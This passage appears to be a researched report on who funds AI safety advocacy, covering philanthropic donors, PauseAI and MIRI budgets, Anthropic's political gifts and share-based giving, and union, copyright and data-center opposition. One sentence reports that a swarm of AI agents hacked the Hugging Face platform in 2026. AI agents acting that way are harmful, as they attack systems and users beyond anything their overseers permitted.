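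But donors who wanted to spend much more on advocacy could do so legally. Moskovitz and Tallinn can give their own money to lobbying groups, as Tallinn has done, and give up only the tax deduction. Charities may also run public campaigns about the dangers of AI without counting them as lobbying, as long as they don't urge people to support or oppose particular legislation.

The field's origins probably matter too. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces it to a small circle of people who saw AI risk as a technical problem. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, to speed up the arrival of AI that could outdo humans at any mental task. It turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system might harm or even kill everyone. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the founders of DeepMind to MIRI's main donor at the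 time, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes early on as social problems for the public to take up, whereas work on extreme AI risk grew up among researchers, technology companies and their donors. Campos and Schiff describe it as an elite-led project. Donors from that background may find it easier to judge a research proposal than a plan for a protest movement.

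Many donors also fear that a clumsy campaign could do harm by turning AI safety into a partisan cause or helping to pass a bad law that legislators leave in place for decades. A poor research project usually just wastes its budget. Some worry that a weak group will use up the little time that congressional staff have for the subject. Few big donors refuse to fund advocacy altogether, but they tend to demand more of the leaders of advocacy groups than of researchers.

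It is also hard to know what campaigns achieve. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wanted a licensing system for advanced AI, met congressional staff more than 400 times in two years and got its edits into three draft bills. Even people who worked there couldn't say how much difference this made. A research group can at least show a donor its papers, although papers are also weak evidence that the research has made anyone safer.

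Advocates reply that research is little use unless rules make companies apply it. If a safety technique makes a model slower or delays its release, a company under pressure from rivals may leave it out. Da Rui and Fournes make a similar argument about policy research in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe a politician who believes an excellent briefing but does nothing, because none of her voters have asked her to act and the industry would fight back. They say this happened at their February 2026 conference in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

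The argument is more convincing for policy research than for technical research. Companies have commercial reasons to adopt methods that make their models more reliable, even without a law, but a draft licensing system has no effect until a legislature passes it. Still, a law that requires safety tests would achieve little if nobody had worked out which tests to run. The argument therefore supports spending more on advocacy, but neither it nor one anecdote from Brussels shows how much more. Coefficient may be shifting slightly toward advocacy, since it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

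### The groups that ask for most

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025. SFF had backed it more than once, but other large donors didn't replace or add to that support. Former staff blame the donors' high bar for advocacy and their own mistakes. The group hired too fast, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two members of its founding team early. Several people who know the donors thought these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The closure is therefore weaker evidence of bias among funders than it may seem, though a research group with similar troubles would have had more funders to apply to. ControlAI's Washington office now does some of the same work.

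PauseAI had raised about €715,000 (roughly $830,000) by December 2025, more than half of it from FLI. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI had operated on under $600,000 over three years, so it presumably still had some of the money. They warned that PauseAI would run out of money in October 2026 without new donations. On this budget, PauseAI built a presence in more than 15 countries and co-organised a march of about 300 people in London in February 2026, which it calls the largest AI safety protest to date. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is more than 250 times everything PauseAI had spent.

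FLI's support for PauseAI is also a small part of FLI's grantmaking. The entire €715,000, if FLI had given it in a single year, would have equaled about 3% of its 2025 grants.

PauseAI's British branch costs about £100,000 a year. It helped get 63 UK politicians to sign a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The parent organisation could fund the branch only until mid-2026, after which the branch had to find its own donors. As that date approached, a public appeal had raised about £5,000.

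PauseAI US is separate from its European namesake and has its own leaders. It has a full-time lobbyist and local groups across the country, and it organises letter-writing campaigns, including one in 2025 against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Both organisations rely on donations, and PauseAI US was looking for more in 2025.

ControlAI has estimated that a campaign to ban superintelligence would cost $50 million a year. That is a little more than FLI spent in 2025, and about a twentieth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. ControlAI would be an obvious recipient of such money, so the figure is better read as a fundraising target than as a neutral estimate. Nobody has run a campaign of that size for a ban, so there is little to check the figure against.

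MIRI's finances have improved the most. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million toward a $6 million goal, including $1.6 million in matching money from SFF, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz then gave his $10 million. MIRI also does policy research on how countries could enforce a halt, so not all of this money pays for campaigning. But a group that favors some of the strongest restrictions can now get a large gift from the field's dominant donor.

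### Dependence on a few donors

A group with only two or three possible donors has good reason to avoid demands those donors dislike. Having several backers only partly reduces this pressure, because groups tend to share the same funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from a technical research group, lists Coefficient, SFF and a fund supported by an association of AI companies among the group's main supporters. Campos and Schiff report that critics call the field a "near-monoculture".

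The people who choose grants sometimes also run the groups that receive them. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were among the twelve people who advised Tallinn on SFF's 2025 round. They sat on the main panel, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. Almost all of MIRI's $1.6 million came from a separate panel, so this doesn't look like self-dealing, but it does show that advisers and grantees belong to the same small community.

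Some advocates suspect that Coefficient's ties to Anthropic make it reluctant to fund pressure on AI companies. They cite Moskovitz's investment and the fact that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, is married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this suspicion, because the halt MIRI seeks would stop the work on which Anthropic's value depends. But the ties could have subtler effects. A donor who believes that AI companies can act responsibly will see less need to campaign against them, and will probably hire and fund people who agree. Such a donor never has to ask a group to soften its demands, because groups that want something else don't get grants or never form.

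Tallinn, who has also invested in Anthropic, deserves the same scrutiny. He is one of five directors of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which refuses donations from Anthropic and other companies trying to build human-level AI. FLI says he is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director. Given his record of funding efforts to restrict AI, the investment is unlikely to have made him timid, but outsiders can't observe how it affects individual decisions.

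FLI is unusually free of donor pressure. Buterin attached no conditions to the 2021 gift and has no role in FLI's decisions. Two years later, FLI called for a pause, which most large AI donors weren't funding anyone to advocate. It might have done so without the gift, since its leaders had worried about advanced AI since 2014, but it didn't have to fear losing the next year's budget. PauseAI has no endowment and could lose its largest source of income if FLI changed its priorities.

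## Why do AI companies and their staff fund calls for regulation?

The AI company Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, making it one of the largest known donors to the campaign for AI safeguards. The company says the public needs these safeguards. Critics suspect it wants them because they would hurt smaller competitors. Money from Anthropic shares could also come to fund much of the work on AI safety, including work by groups that are supposed to monitor Anthropic.

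### The gifts and their terms

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February and another on 21 July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) confirmed that the second gift was in addition to the first. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, so Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of the total by then, and at most about 40% after its second gift.

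In July, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action couldn't use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. The company hadn't mentioned this condition in February, when Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the money as going to a group that backs congressional candidates. The condition may have applied from the start, because Anthropic said in February that the gift was for public education and policy work.

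Limiting Anthropic's money to policy work matters less than it seems, because it frees other donors' money for the three political committees tied to Public First Action, which support candidates. Many tax lawyers also think that a 501(c)(4) group may spend just under half of its money on elections. If they are right, spending Anthropic's $40 million on policy and education would allow the group to spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections.

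Staff gifts to super PACs carry no such condition. Amodei himself gave $1 million, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, reported that Amodei and five employees together gave more than $2.2 million to Public First's super PAC. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that compares news coverage, found in *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026) that outlets disagreed on whether there were four donors or five, and whether they gave $1.26 million or $2.2 million. The two amounts would be consistent if the smaller one excludes Amodei's $1 million.

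### What Anthropic says it wants

In February, Anthropic (2026) argued that AI was improving quickly, that the United States had no federal framework for it, and that "vast resources" had gone to political groups opposing one. It wanted transparency from the developers of the most powerful models, export controls on chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposed preemption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The company denied that this was for its own benefit, saying that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less."

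By July, Anthropic was asking for more than transparency, which it now called "insufficient". Its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These are still safeguards, though a power to block deployment is close to the stronger end of the range of restrictions.

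Some of Anthropic's July requests would plainly help it commercially. Tighter export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and curbs on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, would make Claude harder to imitate. Anthropic's national-security reasons for both may be sincere, but a company with no interest in safety could ask for the same two policies.

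### Raising rivals' costs

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to oversee. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state rules that he said was damaging start-ups.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes how a company could profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs also rise. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit that a large company sells, and $10 for its smaller rivals. If the rivals raise their prices by $6 to cover part of this, the large company can raise its own price by about as much and earn about $5 more per unit. In general, the company gains if the price it can charge rises by more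 than its own average cost. This strategy can be profitable from the start and doesn't require rivals to go bankrupt, whereas a company that sells below cost to drive them out of business has to lose money first and hope to earn it back later.

Regulation can have this effect because many of its costs are fixed. A company needs lawyers, testers and a reporting system whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a safety law that cost every company it covers $20 million a year would take about 0.06% of Anthropic's annual revenue. It would take 20% from a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue.

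Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules can win political support that an openly self-interested company couldn't. His example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly help pay for the campaign. Economists now call such an alliance "bootleggers and Baptists".

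In Sacks's version, people who fear an AI catastrophe are the Baptists and Anthropic is the bootlegger. Kevin Bass, a commentator on X, goes further, describing a "regulatory capture machine" in which profits from Anthropic's shares pay for warnings about AI, the warnings create demand for regulation, and regulation helps Anthropic grow (Bass, 2026).

The Baptists can still be right under Yandle's theory. Alcohol harmed people whether or not bootleggers profited from the Sunday laws, and the dangers of AI likewise don't depend on who gains from regulating it. The theory is more useful as a warning about whom a law covers and exempts, because bootleggers care about those details while Baptists tend to care about whether the law passes.

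### How well the charge fits

The laws that Anthropic has supported don't fit the charge well, at least for start-ups. Anthropic endorsed the best-known of them, California's SB 53, in September 2025, shortly before it passed. Its main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with $100 million in revenue is exempt from these duties, so in the example above it would pay little or nothing instead of 20%. Anthropic also said in February that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models. Many start-ups are customers for such models, so a law that badly hurt start-ups would cost Anthropic sales.

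A revenue threshold doesn't remove the problem entirely. For a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, a $20 million expense is 4% of revenue, more than sixty times Anthropic's share. Investors in a fast-growing start-up may take that future expense into account, and legislators could later lower the threshold. But Anthropic's closest competitors are other very large companies, including OpenAI and Google, which can afford compliance about as easily. The theory holds only if regulation raises rivals' costs much more than Anthropic's, and the laws Anthropic has backed mostly exempt the rivals for which that would be true. The charge is more plausible for export controls, which restrict foreign competitors and cost Anthropic very little.

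Critics on the other side think Anthropic asks for too little. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill from the company. He thought it was stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill to regulate advanced AI, and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. A single national standard would cut legal costs for Anthropic's competitors as well as for Anthropic. The draft therefore looks more like ordinary corporate lobbying for simpler rules, or a compromise meant to get through Congress, than an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

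Rules that burden Anthropic more than its competitors would be a better test of its motives. A power to block dangerous models would first affect whichever company had the most capable one, which has at times been Anthropic. In 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to a news item published with Baeza Garcia's article. Anthropic asked for a blocking power anyway. This counts somewhat in its favour, but a company risks little by asking for a law it doesn't expect to pass. It would count for more if Anthropic kept supporting such a bill when it was about to become law and would delay one of the company's own releases.

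Voluntary safeguards are also evidence of a company's motives, because a company that adopts costly ones alone raises its own costs and nobody else's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the share prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. Its refusal to slow down alone can't settle the question of motive, because it fits both a cynical explanation and a sincere belief that doing so would only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. The offer on evaluators is more useful evidence because Anthropic would bear the cost even if no rival followed.

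Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so investors' reactions to proposed regulation now offer another test of the company's motives. If a bill would raise rivals' costs, unexpected news that it is likely to pass should raise Anthropic's share price and lower the value of smaller competitors. If the bill would mainly restrict Anthropic, the company's shares should fall. Economists often use this method to find out who gains from a regulation. A gain would not prove that Anthropic supported the bill out of self-interest, because a sincere company can benefit by accident. Support for a bill that investors expected to lower Anthropic's share price would be much stronger evidence of a public-spirited motive.

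The same tests apply to the companies and investors who oppose new rules. Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund Leading the Future, owns part of OpenAI and of many smaller AI companies, so lighter regulation would benefit its investments. It says it wants to protect start-ups, but if that were its only concern, it would have little reason to oppose laws that exempt them. Both sides favour policies that suit their businesses and may also believe what they say.

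### The fortune behind future giving

Anthropic's political gifts are tiny compared with the money its listing could release. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the price swung widely over the first three days of trading and ended at $87.64.

The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge was worth about $112 billion at the listing price. But the company's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom.

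Employees' shares are likely to reach charities sooner. About half of the staff take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites estimates that, at $95 a share, the staff's pledges are worth $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each matching share slightly reduces their part of the company. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that Anthropic listed the match as a large non-cash expense in figures it gave to prospective investors.

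Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a company-owned Public Benefit Fund, to which the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half. All of these sums move with the share price:

| Source of giving | Value at $83 a share | Value if the price halves | When the shares become available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $56 billion | Some after about 180 days, the rest by November 2027 |
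| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $35 billion | No timetable yet |
| Company match | $46 billion | $23 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | $10 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026). Even then, the money may sit in donor-advised funds for years, because the law sets no deadline for paying it out.

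Little of this money can pay for politics. Anthropic says it won't use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Charities that receive shares from staff are subject to legal limits on lobbying. Neither restriction applies to the shares that founders and staff keep. If the founders give away 80%, they will still have about $28 billion, or 350 times what Public First Action had raised by June. Their political gifts already extend beyond AI groups. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, one of the seven founders, has begun giving to Republican causes.

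Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Smith (2026) interviewed him before Anthropic's listing for *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff at the payments company Stripe, who estimated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Donors would have to spend 10% of that each year to reach roughly $40 billion. Berger compared the result to four or five Gates Foundations, but said he had "basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient, because each donor will decide individually.

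Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI. Donors and charities have talked about global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare, and Anthropic has mentioned AI's effects on workers as a possible use for its fund. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, expected AI safety grants to pass $1 billion a year soon and perhaps reach several billion. One billion dollars is 2.5% of Berger's $40 billion. Campaigns received roughly 2.5% of AI safety money in 2025, and the same share of $1 billion would be only $25 million a year. Even a small change in donors' preferences could multiply the amount campaigns receive.

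### Watchdogs that depend on what they watch

A restriction that halved Anthropic's share price would cut the value of the founders' pledge by $56 billion. If they keep their promise, charities will bear 80% of any fall in the value of the founders' shares. Even a selfless founder therefore has a conflict of interest. Someone who plans to spend billions on malaria could oppose a pause because a lower share price would leave less money for bed nets.

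The conflict is much weaker for safeguards. A reporting law that costs Anthropic 0.06% of its revenue will hardly affect its share price, and a law that burdens its rivals more could raise it. A pause in AI development would threaten the company's main plan, which Mowshowitz says is to use AI to build better AI faster. People whose giving depends on Anthropic's shares can therefore support testing and transparency at little cost, but would lose a lot from a ban. That may help explain which policies they fund, though many also think a ban is a bad idea for other reasons.

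Critics worry that this bias could spread from donors to the groups they fund. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of advanced AI was becoming "a derivative" of AI companies' valuations, with funding that would rise and fall with them. Stan's example was Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. OpenAI brought in Redwood after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for developers, in July 2026. Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, but that doesn't make their grantmaking independent of Anthropic's share price.

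Bass claims that the stake is worth more than $7.7 billion and sits in Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The couple's spokesperson didn't name the nonprofit, and Bass's figure is unverified. He also says that METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll", but the evidence is poor. METR deliberately moved away from Coefficient's circle of donors and now gets money from the Pew Charitable Trusts and other foundations, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned 2026 essay that is otherwise sympathetic to worries about funding. METR has also publicly questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report.

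A watchdog would in any case gain little by protecting the share price. If Bass's figure is correct and a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 1%, the stake would lose $77 million. A group that received 2% of the foundation's spending might eventually lose about $1.5 million, and much less if the foundation spread the loss over many years. It could lose far more by displeasing the people who decide on its next grant. The greater risk is that donors favour groups whose views they like, as some advocates already suspect Coefficient of doing, and that could happen even if the donors owned no shares.

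METR also depends on AI companies for permission to test unreleased models, and money from Pew doesn't change that. The essay points out that an evaluator could lose its access after publishing a very critical report. A law requiring companies to give evaluators access would solve this problem better than new donors could.

Defenders of the present arrangement point to a growing number of donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Moskovitz, about a fifth of its total that year. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But new donors add less protection if they also own AI shares. The OpenAI Foundation, which may become one of the largest funders in this area, holds 26% of OpenAI. Ten donors with Anthropic stock would protect a group against one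 of them losing interest, but not against a crash in AI stocks. Money from crypto fortunes or from old foundations such as Ford and MacArthur gives better protection, although such a crash could also reduce the value of other investments.

Selling early would do more. A charity can usually sell donated shares with little or no tax and put the money into something else. If it received $10 billion in Anthropic shares and sold half before the price halved, it would have $7.5 billion left instead of $5 billion. Founders and most staff can't do this yet because their sales are restricted, and the Public Benefit Fund hasn't announced any plan to sell. Some donors may also choose to keep their shares, because the shares will probably be worth more if AI advances faster than expected, which is when safety work would be most urgent. But they will have a conflict of interest for as long as they hold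 them.

A crash might also matter less than it seems, because safety groups would need less money if AI slowed down. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, a grantmaker in the field, raised the possibility of an 80% fall in AI companies' value within two years. Of the people whose comments he collected, one put the chance at 10% or more, and another suggested that funding would be "worth much less in that world". After an 80% fall, the founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion, still more than ten times what Coefficient expected to give to all causes in 2026.

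The cause of the crash would determine whether the need for money also fell. A treaty that stopped the development of dangerous systems would reduce the need for evaluators, though somebody would still have to check that countries obeyed it. A technical dead end would also give safety groups more time. But Anthropic's shares could also collapse because a competitor overtook it or, as Chen mentions, because the government shut it down in favour of another company. AI would then keep advancing while much of the money for monitoring it disappeared. Safety groups could protect themselves by asking donors to sell shares as soon as the restrictions end in 2027, and to sell enough to cover several years of grants.

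## What do unions, copyright holders and local opponents contribute?

The New York Times spent $13.3 million on lawsuits against AI companies in 2025, more than the identifiable advocacy money from the largest AI safety donors that year, which was about $10.7 million. Unions and residents near planned data centers also fight AI with their own money or unpaid time. Copyright holders, unions and residents are all defending something specific, such as a copyright, a job or a neighbourhood, and many would accept terms that let AI development continue.

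### Unions

Public records don't show how much unions spend on AI. Large US unions file yearly accounts with the Labor Department that separate politics and lobbying from bargaining, but they don't separate work on AI from work on wages or health insurance. When a union negotiates a contract with a clause on AI, it reports the cost as representing members, so no count of AI spending includes it.

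Unions could contribute large sums because they have so many members. A dollar a year from each of the Teamsters' roughly 1.3 million members would be nearly twice what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the AI Policy Network and Encode together spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

Members also lose pay when they strike. Film and television writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118, and AI was one of the main issues in both strikes. If each of about 11,500 writers lost only $5,000, the strike cost them more than $57 million, which is more than the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025. Only part of that should count toward AI, since the writers were also fighting over streaming payments and staffing.

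They won terms for using AI. Studios can't make writers use it, and must tell them when material they are given to work on was generated by it. Writers may use it if the company agrees. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers. It then struck against video game companies for almost eleven months, mainly over AI, and settled in 2025 for similar protections. SAG-AFTRA has also signed agreements with AI voice companies so that members can license copies of their own voices, which suggests it isn't trying to get rid of the technology.

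Other unions mostly want safeguards at work. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, launched an AI agenda in October 2025 that includes bargaining rights over new technology and limits on automated management. Its California affiliate backed a bill that year to require human review when employers rely on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. National Nurses United wants hospitals to show that an AI tool is safe before they use it on patients.

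The Teamsters have asked for something closer to a ban, but only in one industry. They backed California bills to require a trained human on board heavy driverless trucks. The legislature passed one in 2023 and another in 2024, and Newsom vetoed both. Under such a law, a company could still develop the software, but it would have to keep paying someone to sit in the truck, which removes most of the savings. The law would not slow work on chatbots or on the advanced models that worry AI safety groups.

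Some unions gain from AI. Data centers provide work for electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, and building-trades unions have supported their construction. Many of these unions belong to the AFL-CIO, so the federation would probably find it hard to back a moratorium on data centers, let alone a pause in AI.

AI companies pay for some union work. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to fund a $23 million academy, run with the American Federation of Teachers, that trains teachers to use AI. This funding deserves the same suspicion as a safety group's dependence on donors with Anthropic shares, though it doesn't prove that the union, which signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, has softened its views.

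### Copyright holders

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and has since sued Perplexity, an AI search company. In the first case, it wants money and an injunction to stop the two companies from copying its work, according to The New York Times Company's *Commitments and Contingent Liabilities*.

Unusually, outsiders can follow the cost, because the company lists it separately in its results. It was $10.8 million in 2024, according to Best of AI. In the four quarters of 2025 it was $4.4 million (The New York Times Company, 2026), $3.5 million (PPC Land, 2026), $2.4 million (TheWrap, *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time*) and $3.0 million (the company's *Form 8-K*, 2026). In the first three quarters of 2026 it was $4.2 million (The New York Times Company, 2026), $4.6 million (PPC Land, 2026) and $3.8 million (久遠, 2026, *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に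 営業利益16.4%増*). The total from January 2024 to September 2026 is about $36.7 million.

| Period | The Times's AI litigation costs |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $10.8 million |
| 2025 | $13.3 million |
| January to September 2026 | $12.6 million |

The company's leaders have quoted a lower number. Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, put AI-related legal fees at $20 million over two and a half years. The publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, has said "more than $20 million". The quarterly disclosures are the better source, and their total had passed $28 million by the end of March 2026. The executives may have been using an old figure or leaving out costs other than lawyers' fees.

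The Times can afford this. The $13.3 million was about 0.5% of its 2025 revenue and 3% of its operating profit. Legal costs, unlike lobbying costs, are also tax-deductible, so the $4.2 million it spent in early 2026 cost $3.1 million after tax.

The case could still end in a severe restriction. In September 2026, all three parties presented their arguments for a ruling without a full trial. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), a win for the Times could severely disrupt the AI industry's business models, while a loss could weaken publishers' ability to control and charge for the use of their work. OpenAI argues in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the court has been narrowing the case by dismissing claims, most recently in August 2026. It also accuses the Times of invading users' privacy by demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

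OpenAI's own legal bill is unknown. The company was defending 22 copyright suits in the United States and 8 abroad in July 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT spent $20 million for its 1 lawsuit v. OpenAI* (2026).

But an injunction may be most useful to a publisher for negotiating a better price. The Times already licenses its content to Amazon, as Particle News notes, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year, which is more than it spends on all its AI lawsuits. The Times objects to unpaid use, and many other large publishers dropped any such objection to OpenAI when they signed licensing deals with it.

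Record labels have moved in the same direction. In 2024 the three largest sued Suno and Udio, which generate music from text prompts. By the end of November 2025, Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with both companies. The settlements came with licensing deals, which give the two labels some reason to want the AI companies that pay them to grow.

Authors have won the largest payment so far. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of pirated books. On 20 July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that this comes to about $3,000 a book, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. Several objectors have appealed.

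The copyright class action against Anthropic didn't need philanthropic funding. Lawyers in such cases usually cover the costs and take a share of whatever they recover. Here the lawyers asked for 12.5% of the $1.5 billion settlement, or $187.5 million, and the judge awarded them less (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026), but still over $100 million (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). This arrangement works because copyright law can require a large payment for each of hundreds of thousands of past infringements. Preventing a catastrophe produces no settlement for lawyers to share, so campaigns for safety laws need donors.

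The settlement also did little to restrict AI, because it gave Anthropic good reason to buy its books but no new reason to build weaker models. Anthropic paid for taking pirated copies. An earlier ruling in the case had allowed it to train its models on books it acquired lawfully, and JURIST notes that this ruling still stands. The $1.5 billion was 37 times what the company gave Public First Action in 2026, but only about 0.1% of its value when its shares were listed four months later.

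### Local opponents of data centers

Putting a data center to a vote takes very little money. Local officials decide on zoning and many tax breaks, as Bisnow's *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil* points out, so opponents need to persuade a town rather than Congress. Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city of about 12,000 people, seems to have been the first in the US to hold such a referendum. *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the campaign before the vote in April 2026.

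The Wisconsin referendum passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Voters must now approve large tax-funded development districts before the city can create them. Katzenberger (2026) reported in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* that the measure restricts future projects and that its backers hoped other towns would copy it.

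Petitions elsewhere were just as small. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a group called No Janesville Data Center needed 3,915 signatures to force a vote that could stop an $8 billion project. The clerk certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Opponents of a $6 billion project in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122.

If a campaign paid $10 per signature, Janesville's petition would cost about $39,000 and Wilmington's about $11,000, though volunteers can collect signatures for almost nothing. Statewide petitions cost far more. An Ohio group that wanted a constitutional ban on data centers above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 valid signatures, which would cost more than $4 million at the same rate. Its proposal wasn't among the measures that went to a vote in November, all of which were local.

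Small groups also lose on technicalities. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions didn't include legal descriptions of the land, and both a residents' group and a property company went to court. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that voters there couldn't hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. A little outside money would probably help these groups most if they spent it on legal advice.

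National nonprofits already provide some help. The Halt the Harm Network tracks bills, and Good Jobs First studies subsidies. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a Good Jobs First projection that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centers will cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters connected these tax breaks with school closures. Research like this costs little to share, since one report on a state's tax breaks can serve every campaign in the state.

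Politicians have given local opponents much more publicity than those opponents could have bought. According to an NPR analysis published by MPR News (2026), campaigns and outside groups spent over $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centers in races for governor and Congress between January and early September 2026. Republicans and Democrats made largely the same complaints, about tax breaks and electricity bills.

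On 3 November 2026, opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states. Ohio held 21 of the votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centers. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

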